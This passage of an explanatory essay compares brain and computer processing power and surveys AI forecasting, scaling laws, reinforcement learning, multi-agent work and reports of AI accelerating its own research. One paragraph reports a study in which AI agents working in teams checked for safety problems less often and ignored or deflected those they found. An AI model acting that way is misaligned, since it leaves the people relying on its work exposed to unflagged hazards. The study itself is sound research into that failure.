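The comparison also assumes that chips always work at their peak. Training usually achieves half of that or less, although switching to 8-bit numbers, which Carlsmith thinks are precise enough, would double the peak. Large AI data centres also draw only 60 to 80% of their electrical capacity on average, according to Epoch AI.

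The hardware could therefore plausibly do a million brains' worth of arithmetic, give or take a factor of a hundred. Running a million human-level minds would also require software that matched a brain's abilities while using no more than 10^15 FLOP/s per copy. Nor would this much arithmetic necessarily let the site run one mind a million times as clever as a person.

### How fast a model thinks

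Clock rate is a misleading measure of thinking speed. A 2-gigahertz chip's clock rate is 10 million times Bostrom's peak rate for a neuron, 200 signals per second, but a language model needs millions of clock cycles to produce one token.

In Nexithon Technologies' example of a lightly loaded Rubin system, each user got 161 tokens per second. A token is about three quarters of an English word, so this is roughly 7,200 words a minute, about 48 times as fast as people speak (about 150 words a minute). Even the 32 tokens per second on the busy system were about ten times the speed of speech.

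At 161 tokens per second, the model takes 6.2 milliseconds per token, or about 12 million clock cycles at 2 gigahertz. If it has 120 layers, each layer takes about 52 microseconds. Much of that time goes to reading memory and exchanging data between chips, which a faster clock wouldn't speed up.

A rough calculation shows why the lead is tens of times rather than millions. A spoken word takes about 0.4 seconds, enough time for at most 80 neurons to fire in sequence at 5 ms each. The model needs about 1.3 tokens per word, or 160 layers in sequence. It therefore takes a similar number of successive steps, each about 100 times as fast.

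Models lose some of this lead when they write out their reasoning before answering. At 161 tokens per second, 10,000 tokens of reasoning take about a minute, and a person might answer an easy question sooner.

### Talking and sending data

Machines have a much larger advantage in communication. Speech at 150 words a minute, stored as plain text, comes to about 120 bits per second. A GB300's connection to its building's network carries 800 billion bits per second, nearly 7 billion times as much.

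This ratio exaggerates the difference in useful information, because a few words can remind a listener of a lot that both people already know. But machines can also send things that people can't put into words, including skills that a person would have to teach. The 128 GB of parameters in the 64-billion-parameter example would take 1.3 seconds to cross that link, and the receiving machine would then have everything the model had learned.

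The link may carry more data per second than the connections between distant parts of a brain. AI researcher Paul Christiano gave Carlsmith a rough estimate that these parts exchange a total of about 10^9 bytes per second, a hundredth of what the GB300's link can carry. Carlsmith did not check this figure, and it depends on how many bits each signal carries. If it is roughly right, bandwidth alone wouldn't stop two distant machines from working together as closely as two parts of a brain.

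### Simulated brains and brain-like chips

The largest brain simulations now have as many neurons as a person. In *CerebroSim*, Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026) simulated 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses on 18,432 nodes of LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen. They divided the brain into about 20,000 small blocks and used brain scans to estimate how strongly the blocks connect to each other. The program chose the individual connections at random within these constraints.

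The neurons in Feng and colleagues' simulation are very simple. Each one adds up its inputs, gradually loses charge, and fires when it reaches a threshold. The synapses never change, so the simulated brain can't learn. The team left learning out because they thought there was too little biological evidence to model it reliably across the whole brain.

This simplicity also saves memory, because the program can recreate each synapse from the same random numbers whenever a signal arrives, instead of storing it. In a smaller test, this and a more compact index cut memory use to 22% of the original. This method wouldn't work for a simulated brain that had learned something, because its synapses would no longer match the random numbers.

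The run shows why FLOP/s alone are a poor guide. It sustained 2.4 × 10^16 FLOP/s, about 1% of the nodes' theoretical peak. Neurons send many tiny messages to scattered places, while computer networks and memory work best with large blocks of data. The average message was 357 bytes, so the software bundled messages together. When a signal would take many milliseconds to travel along an axon in a real brain, the computer could also send it while other calculations continued. With these methods, 128 times as many nodes did 116 times as much arithmetic on a proportionally larger simulated network.

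A computer can simulate far fewer neurons when each is modelled in more detail. Feng and colleagues cite a simulation of a mouse's cortex that used 145,728 nodes of Japan's Fugaku supercomputer for 9 million neurons, about 1/10,000 of the number in CerebroSim. Simulations can also run slower than the brain. In *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs* (2025), Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues simulated 4 million neurons from the visual areas of a macaque on 32 older GPUs, and each second of brain activity took about 15 seconds to simulate. They expect their method to reach 20 billion neurons on JUPITER, a European supercomputer, but their largest test used 1,024 GPUs and about 230 million neurons.

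Neuromorphic chips imitate neurons in their circuits and typically do work only when a signal arrives. In 2024 Intel announced Hala Point as the largest system of this kind, with 1.15 billion neurons on 1,152 chips in a case the size of a microwave oven. Intel says the system has roughly as many neurons as an owl's brain and can run all of them 20 times as fast as a human brain. About 75 such machines would have as many neurons as a person. eeNews Europe's *World’s largest neuromorphic supercomputer aims at 10bn neurons* describes a German company's plan for a system with almost nine times as many neurons as Hala Point.

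None of these systems thinks like the brain whose neuron count it matches. Hala Point isn't meant for modelling brains, and CerebroSim's connections are random, so they contain none of what a person learns. Language models have no simulated neurons of this kind, yet they can do far more of the tasks people use their brains for than these systems can.

### Forecasts based on the brain

Forecasters have used these comparisons to predict when AI would match people. Moravec's retina estimate gave about 10^14 calculations per second for the whole brain, and in 1998 he expected cheap machines to have that much power in the 2020s. He was right about the hardware, since by 2020 a V100 that cost about $10,000 could perform 10^14 FLOP/s.

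Bostrom's 1998 essay gave a range of 10^14 to 10^17 operations per second. He took the lower figure from Moravec and calculated the upper one from the brain's synapses:

10^11 neurons × 5,000 synapses × 100 signals per second × 5 bits ≈ 10^17

He expected the fastest computers to reach the lower figure between 2004 and 2008 and the upper one between 2015 and 2024. IBM's Blue Gene/L passed 10^14 in 2005, and Fugaku had passed 10^17 by 2020, so both predictions were correct. But his firing rate was probably at least 100 times too high. With Carlsmith's rates, the same formula gives 2.5 × 10^14 to 2.5 × 10^15.

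In 2020 no computer could do everything a person can, even though the predicted hardware had arrived on time. Both men knew that software was a separate problem, but they could not measure it with this comparison. Running a trained model also takes far less computing than training one. Carlsmith gives the example of an image classifier that needs 10^10 FLOP to label a picture but took 10^19 FLOP to train, a billion times as much.

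Open Philanthropy asked Ajeya Cotra to forecast when human-level AI would arrive, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*. In her 2020 report, which drew on Carlsmith's work, she made several guesses, or "anchors", about how much computing it would take to train such a system. Some started from the brain's computing and varied the length of the tasks the AI would have to learn, from seconds to years. The largest was all the computing done by the nervous systems of all animals throughout evolution, nearly all of it in nematode worms. She combined the anchors in a weighted average, projected how fast computing and software would improve, and estimated when developers could afford the training. Her central forecast was the early 2050s.

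Eliezer Yudkowsky thought the method was fundamentally flawed. He argued that evolution and engineers work so differently that the computing one needed is poor evidence of what the other will need. He also expected some new idea to make the calculation irrelevant, much as people learned to build aeroplanes between 1900 and 1920. The evolution anchor also isn't a firm upper limit, because it leaves out the computing needed to simulate the animals' environment.

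Holden Karnofsky, who helped found Open Philanthropy, accepted most of the specific criticisms he had heard, but argued in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* that the method is useful for setting rough limits on the date. This defence is reasonable, though it gives little support to any single year.

The blogger Scott Alexander reviewed Cotra's record in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026). He thinks she was right that AI would improve mainly through more computing, and fairly accurate about spending and chip prices. Her biggest mistake was expecting better software methods to make training about 30% more efficient each year, when the actual figure was around 200%. Her main source for that estimate was a paper on image classifiers, and she had written that she spent less time on this part of the model than on any other.

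Hardware and software together therefore improved about 10.7-fold a year, rather than the 3.6-fold she had expected. Alexander estimates the gap between the AI of 2020 and human-level AI at about twelve orders of magnitude, which would take nearly 22 years to close at 3.6-fold a year but less than 12 at 10.7-fold. When John Crox used the higher growth rate in Tom Davidson's later version of the model, the forecast moved from 2043 to 2030.

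By early 2026, serious forecasts for human-level AI ranged from the late 2020s to the 2040s, and Cotra's original forecast looked about twenty years too late. Yudkowsky had correctly expected it sooner than she did, but Alexander doesn't think her error was due to a new idea of the kind Yudkowsky predicted. The main candidate for such an idea is the discovery, around 2024, that models do better when they work longer on each answer, and Alexander considers this too small a change to explain the error.

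Alexander also replies that the strangest anchors made little difference, because the highest and lowest cancelled out. Without them, the estimate is based on the human brain and tasks of hours to days, and the date is almost the same. That doesn't show that the remaining anchor is right, but at 10.7-fold growth a year, even a hundredfold error in the brain's FLOP/s would move the date by only about two years.

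The growth rate matters much more, and Cotra's model used single values instead of ranges for important parts of it, such as the pace of software and chip improvements. The AI safety researcher Marius Hobbhahn criticised this choice, which made the model overconfident. The model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the middle of the range that forecasters were discussing by 2026.

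## What more computing does for machine intelligence

Forecasts like Cotra's assume that a system with more computing can do more. Bostrom's argument depends on the same assumption, which he supports mainly by comparing humans with other apes. Elephants and whales are harder to reconcile with this assumption, because they have larger brains than we do and at least one species has more neurons.

### Neuron counts in elephants and whales

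*The elephant brain in numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, 2014) reports 257 billion neurons in the brain of an African elephant, three times as many as in a human brain. But 251 billion were in the cerebellum. The elephant's cerebral cortex, the region scientists associate most closely with reasoning, had only 5.6 billion, about a third as many as ours. Most mammals have about four neurons in the cerebellum for every one in the cortex, while the elephant has about 45. The extra cerebellar neurons may help control its trunk or process the very low sounds elephants use to communicate.

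Estimates of whale neuron counts depend on the counting method. *Quantitative relationships in delphinid neocortex* (Mortensen et al., 2014) used stereology and concluded that long-finned pilot whales have over 37 billion neurons in the neocortex, more than any other mammal studied, including humans. For the minke whale, an earlier team used stereology to estimate 12.8 billion, while *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale* reports 3.2 billion using the dissolving method. Extending a formula for hoofed mammals, which are close relatives of whales, gives about 3 billion for a pilot whale.

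The table lists counts from the dissolving method.

| Species | Brain mass | Neurons in the cerebral cortex |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 1,460 g | 16.3 billion |
| Chimpanzee | 449 g | 6 to 7 billion |
| African elephant | 4,420 g | 5.6 billion |
| Minke whale | 2,684 g | 3.2 billion |
| Baboon | 152 g | 2.9 billion |
| Giraffe | 700 g | 1.7 billion |
| Rhesus monkey | 93 g | 1.7 billion |

Sparse sampling doesn't fully explain why the higher whale neuron count is four times the lower one, though Herculano-Houzel and her colleagues, who reported the lower count, blame it. The earlier researchers examined 12 or 13 slices out of more than 3,000 and counted at most 215 neurons per brain, but a random sample of 215 neurons has an error of only about 7%. Uneven sampling doesn't explain the difference either, because the older estimate implies an average of about 11,300 neurons per milligram of cortex,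 and even the densest piece in the new study had only 4,510.

The new, lower count seems more likely, although it comes from half of one whale's brain. The stain used for this count also picked out 54 billion neurons in the whale's cerebellum, and *Cellular scaling rules for the brain of Artiodactyla* reports that hoofed mammals also have few cortical neurons for the size of their brains. The count could still be too low. If the stain had missed 10 billion cortical neurons, the researchers would have counted them among the cortex's 133 billion other cells, where they would be hard to notice.

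Herculano-Houzel considers the number of cortical neurons the best anatomical predictor of an animal's cognitive ability. This number puts mammals in a plausible order, with humans first and great apes next, unless pilot whales really have 37 billion cortical neurons, which would be a large exception to her rule. The total number of neurons is a poor predictor either way, because by that measure elephants should be far cleverer than people.

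Neurons also differ between species. Those in a minke whale's cortex branch less and have fewer sites for incoming signals than those of a giraffe, whose brain weighs about a quarter as much. All of the whale's cortical neurons contain a protein that produces heat, so they may use some of their energy to keep the brain warm. Szegedi and colleagues note that the human cortex has a higher proportion of inhibitory neurons, which restrain the activity of others, than a rodent's cortex. With so many differences at once, comparisons between species can't isolate the effect of neuron count.

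### Training one larger model

AI developers can run a cleaner test, because they can train the same design at many sizes. They can use extra computing to train a larger model, run a model for longer on each problem, or run more copies of it. The evidence is most precise for training larger models.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that a model's loss falls smoothly as training uses more computing. Loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A loss of 2 corresponds to a typical probability of e^-2, or about 14%. Kaplan's group found that the loss was proportional to:

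(training compute)^-0.05

Ten times as much computing therefore lowers the loss by about 11%, and halving the loss takes about a million times as much.

This formula lets the loss fall towards zero, which can't be right, because nobody can predict every word of a text. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), who discovered the Chinchilla law, trained over 400 models and fitted a formula with a floor in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*:

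loss = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The floor of 1.69 reflects the unpredictability of the text itself. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as it trains on more data.

DeepMind's model Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which gives a loss of 1.937. With ten times as much computing, it is best to make both numbers about 3.2 times as large. The loss then falls by just 3.7%, to 1.865, but the part above the floor of 1.69 falls by 29%, from 0.247 to 0.175. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues reanalysed the data in *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) and got a floor of 1.82 and different constants. With their figures, the part above the floor falls by 34%.

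The formula also shows that adding parameters is of limited use without more training data. Even an infinitely large model trained on 1.4 trillion tokens would have a loss of 1.853, barely better than the model with 221 billion parameters and 3.2 times as much data.

### When a small fall in loss matters

Comparing Chinchilla with Gopher shows how much a small difference in loss can matter. DeepMind had previously trained Gopher, a model four times as large as Chinchilla, on about a fifth as much data, with roughly the same amount of computing. By Hoffmann's formula, Gopher's loss should be 1.993, only 0.056 higher than Chinchilla's. On MMLU, the test of general knowledge, Gopher scored 60% and Chinchilla 67.5%.

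The difference can be much larger in tasks with many steps. Suppose a model gets each step right 99% of the time, and one mistake ruins the result. It would complete a 100-step task 37% of the time. If its error rate per step fell by 29%, like the part of the loss above the floor, it would succeed 49% of the time. With an error rate of 0.1% per step, it would succeed 90% of the time.

The way a test is scored can make steady progress look like a sudden jump. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) examined tests such as multiplying or adding long numbers. Larger models seemed to acquire the skill abruptly when only perfectly correct answers counted, but most of the improvement was gradual when each correct digit earned partial credit. The jump is still real for a user who needs the whole number to be right.

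A lower loss can also reflect little useful improvement, because loss is an average over all kinds of text and a model can lower it by learning common patterns in web pages or the names of minor football players. The formula also doesn't predict which skills will improve. A model may predict text about surgery very well and still be unable to control a surgical robot, because text contains little of the information needed to do so.

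### Training on problems with answers

Much of the recent progress comes from reinforcement learning, which can improve a model without adding parameters. In its January 2025 paper on DeepSeek-R1, the Chinese company DeepSeek described giving its existing model V3 mathematics and programming problems and rewarding correct answers. Accuracy on AIME, a difficult American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. DeepSeek later reported that this took about 101,000 GPU-hours, compared with 2.8 million for V3's original training.

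The non-profit METR tracks AI progress by time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete with a given probability, usually 50% or 80%. It measures a task's length by how long people take to do it. According to the forum post *METR Time Horizons*, these horizons were growing about tenfold a year by early 2026, compared with about threefold before 2024. The post predicts slower growth once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of spending on computing. This is plausible because a company can increase a small budget tenfold much more easily than a large one.

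Reinforcement learning also has diminishing returns within a single run. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to compare methods. As computing increased, performance followed an S-shaped curve towards a ceiling, which was higher for some methods than others. Raising the ceiling may therefore take a better method rather than more computing.

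Reinforcement learning is harder to use where nobody can quickly check the answer. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reports new METR results that include more open-ended work. Models designed tests of AI ability, but METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). More computing may improve models' judgement too, but progress on coding and mathematics is a poor guide to how fast.

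### Letting a model think for longer

A trained model can use extra computing by writing out more reasoning before it answers. Google raised the maximum output of Gemini 4 Argon from 64,000 to a million tokens, according to Hindustan Times' *Google Gemini 4 Argon is Alphabet's most advanced model yet*. This lets the model try an approach, detect a mistake and start again within one answer.

Long reasoning takes time as well as hardware. On the lightly loaded Rubin system, generating a million tokens would take about an hour and three quarters. Each token depends on the ones before it, so adding chips can shorten this time only by speeding up each token.

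Separate attempts can run at the same time. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of n independent attempts succeeds is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

A model that solves a problem 5% of the time has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 50 attempts. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) tested this with software bugs. The model fixed 15.9% of the bugs with one attempt at each, and 56% with 250 attempts at each.

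They could recognise the successful attempts because the software came with automatic tests. Without such a test, the user has to pick the right answer from 250 candidates. One solution is to take the most common answer, which raised DeepSeek's score on AIME from 71.0% to 86.7%. But this fails if the model makes the same mistake most of the time, and Brown's group found that its accuracy stopped improving after a few hundred attempts.

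The formula also assumes that the attempts are independent. Copies of one model share the same gaps in knowledge, so a problem that needs an idea the model lacks may have a success rate close to zero. If the rate is one in a million, all fifty attempts will fail 99.995% of the time.

### Running many copies

Copies are more useful when they work on different parts of a project. In October 2026, Axiom Math announced in *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* that dozens of AI agents had produced a computer-checked version of the classification of finite simple groups. This theorem lists the basic building blocks of all finite symmetries, and the human proof runs to about 15,000 pages. The agents, directed by Axiom's staff, finished in 24 days. Their work exposed errors in the published arguments, most of them minor.

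Formalising a known proof is exceptionally easy to divide among agents. A long proof consists of many smaller results, each with an exact statement, so one agent can use a result while another is still proving it. The checking software rejects any step that doesn't follow, so the agents don't have to trust one another's work. The agents had a human proof to follow, so their success is better evidence of how well copies can divide work than of how well they can discover things together.

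Other work is much harder to split. When a programmer looks for the cause of a rare fault, the result of each test often determines the next one. Adding more agents does not shorten a year-long drug trial if they can only wait for the result. A large team also has to keep its members informed. Thirty agents form 435 pairs, and a hundred form 4,950, so they need a coordinator or some other way to avoid every agent having to talk to every other.

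Teams of AI agents can also introduce new mistakes. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan et al., 2026) compared single agents with teams on software and consulting tasks. Agents in teams checked for safety problems less often and were more likely to ignore or deflect the ones they found. The paper attributes much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in groups to assume that someone else will act. Naming one agent as safety lead helped, as did having a coordinator publish a safety specification, but group chats and mutual criticism did not reliably help.

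These results suggest that extra copies can greatly increase how much work a system does, provided that someone can divide and check the work. But each copy is no cleverer than the original, as with Sotala's 12,000 digital minds.

### More computing or better methods?

Developers improved their methods while adding chips, so it is hard to say how much each contributed. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimates that better methods halved the computing needed to reach a given loss about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, but attributes more of the overall improvement to growth in computing.

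Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found that gains from better methods are closely connected to gains from more computing. They tried to account for a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency implied by earlier work. In small experiments, the main innovations they tested explained less than a tenfold gain. They could explain about 7,000-fold only by including methods that save more computing as models get larger. Most of that gain came from the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Much of the transformer's benefit therefore appears only when a developer has a lot of hardware.

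More computing also helps researchers find better methods, because they need it to test their ideas. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, built a model in which spending on computing drives this kind of progress. Since both computing and METR's time horizons had grown at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, they concluded that the growth rates must be proportional, so if computing grew half as fast, time horizons would too. But they assume away the possibility that people now argue about most, that AI could keep improving its own software without more hardware.

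### Is AI speeding up its own development?

In November 2026, METR reported that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR's staff had spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing employees. They said the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate.

The evidence for a recent speed-up in AI progress came partly from Anthropic's own index, which combines many benchmarks. Since October 2025, the index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR as confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause this. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI doing research work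 but considered that number very uncertain.

Outsiders can't check most of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed the majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended this as a way to avoid giving other companies a roadmap. In a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to tell by how much.

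METR acknowledges weaknesses in the visible evidence. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the overall improvement. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster by comparison. METR saw no major obstacle to further acceleration in the next 12 months, but its view of the possible obstacles had changed several times during the investigation.

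Better methods aren't the only alternative to faster growth in training compute, because researchers also use computing for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that Anthropic had a strong incentive to give its faster researchers more computing to work with. He uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

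Labour includes people and AI. A company with ten times as much labour but no more computing for experiments makes progress only about 3.5 times as fast. It needs ten times as much of both to go ten times as fast. When the two grow together, in the formula computing accounts for 45% of the growth. Tadepalli concludes that AI itself accounts for less than half of Anthropic's speed-up.

His estimate depends on how much research computing Anthropic actually added, which isn't in the public report. But he is right that METR's statement about training compute doesn't settle the matter. If his estimate is right, faster AI research still needs a growing supply of chips, whereas METR's 80% figure would mean that a company could speed up much more with the chips it already has.

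The same formula gives a reason to doubt the largest productivity gains that employees report. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said that its latest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. That would make software progress 3.9 times as fast even without extra computing for experiments, which is nearly double METR's central estimate. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence. Lines of code are a less subjective measure, and Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026) calculated from this that coding agents had more than doubled each researcher's output, provided that the new code was as good and as concise as the old. Some of his colleagues at METR disagreed.

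By contrast, Google DeepMind reported no significant overall acceleration of its own research in October 2026, according to *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026). AI wrote more than 75% of the company's production code, but people still had to edit about 88% of changes. They also chose the research directions, designed the experiments and worked out why training runs went wrong. The report drew on a survey of 12 senior managers and specialists.

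DeepMind's figures are closer to METR's than the two headlines suggest. DeepMind's internal index of 92 tests had risen by 0.118 points a month since April 2026, compared with 0.091 before. The new rate is 1.3 times the old one, which matches the bottom of METR's range for Anthropic. The difference was not statistically significant, so DeepMind could not rule out chance, but that is only weak evidence that the pace had not changed. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, which DeepMind attributed to more investment and computing.

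By late November, DeepMind's public position had shifted. Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior vice-president at DeepMind and Google's chief AI architect, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). He seems to have meant AI that helps to build its successors, rather than the stricter sense of AI that designs them without human help. His remark came without measurements like those in the October report, so it is better evidence of what DeepMind's leaders believe than of how fast its research is progressing.

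Writers disagree about how far to extrapolate. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks a simple extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, though he allows that the estimates may be wrong or unexpected obstacles may appear. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, cites data on ordinary work inside AI companies, where models could handle tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI with an 80% success rate. Extrapolations from METR's benchmark had predicted tasks 41 and 33 times as long, respectively.

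Part of this gap exists because METR measures how long a generally skilled person takes, and a company's own experts may do the same task up to ten times faster. Even a tenfold adjustment leaves at least a threefold difference. Having models do short tasks can still speed up research a good deal if staff can check the results quickly, so Naam's figures don't refute METR's estimate. They are stronger evidence against the idea that current models could soon run a research programme unsupervised.

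### Do hard problems cancel out the extra power?

*Complexity no Bar to AI*, by the writer Gwern, sets out and replies to Naam's earlier argument that intelligence gets harder to increase as it grows. Naam starts from computational complexity theory, which studies how quickly the work needed to solve a problem grows with its size. If a problem with n parts takes 2^n steps, a million times as much computing raises the largest solvable n by only about 20. If designing a mind is like this, even enormous amounts of hardware would bring only small gains.

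In a milder version of the argument, the difficulty of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence. Suppose a team with an intelligence of 1 can build an AI with an intelligence of 2, which has a difficulty of 4. The AI is twice as intelligent as the team, so it can manage a difficulty of 8 and build a successor with an intelligence of √8, or about 2.83. The next one reaches 3.36, and later AIs keep improving by smaller amounts, approaching a limit of 4.

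This result depends on a fixed amount of hardware. If each generation has twice as much computing as the one before, and twice the computing allows twice the difficulty, the series becomes 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. Gwern makes the same general point, that a capable system or its owner can acquire more resources. Whether they can do so fast enough depends on factories, electricity and money, which complexity theory doesn't address.

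Gwern's other main reply is that the theorems usually concern perfect answers to the worst possible cases. The travelling salesman problem, for example, is to find the shortest route through a set of cities, and finding the exact answer can take an impossibly long time. Yet by 2007, researchers had found a route through 1,904,711 cities around the world that was within 0.0474% of the shortest possible length. A delivery company doesn't need a shorter route than that. Chess and Go are also very hard in theory, but computers beat the best players at both without solving either game completely.

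Complexity theory also ignores constant factors. Even when difficulty rises steeply, a machine that works a million times faster than its rival can solve somewhat harder problems, and a small lead can be enough to win a contract or a war. These replies show that complexity theory doesn't put a low limit on machine intelligence, but the returns to more computing may still be small. Under the scaling laws, each further reduction in loss takes much more computing, and nobody knows how steeply the difficulty of designing a better mind rises.

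### Slow institutions

Faster research at AI companies need not change the rest of the world at the same speed. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, accept that advanced AI could transform society but expect people and organisations to adapt more slowly than the technology improves. Narayanan and Kapoor had argued in *AI as Normal Technology* that inventing a method, turning it into a product and getting people to use it happen at different speeds. They expected the economic effects to take decades.

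Before a hospital can use a better diagnostic model, it has to test the model, train its staff, connect its records and decide who is responsible for mistakes. More chips, even enough to run a million copies of the model, do little to shorten this work, although more capable AI might help with some of it.

This argument is about the effects of machine intelligence, so it doesn't contradict the evidence that more computing makes models more capable. It is weakest for AI research itself, because a company that uses AI to improve AI already controls the software, computers and staff, and can adopt a new model the day training ends.
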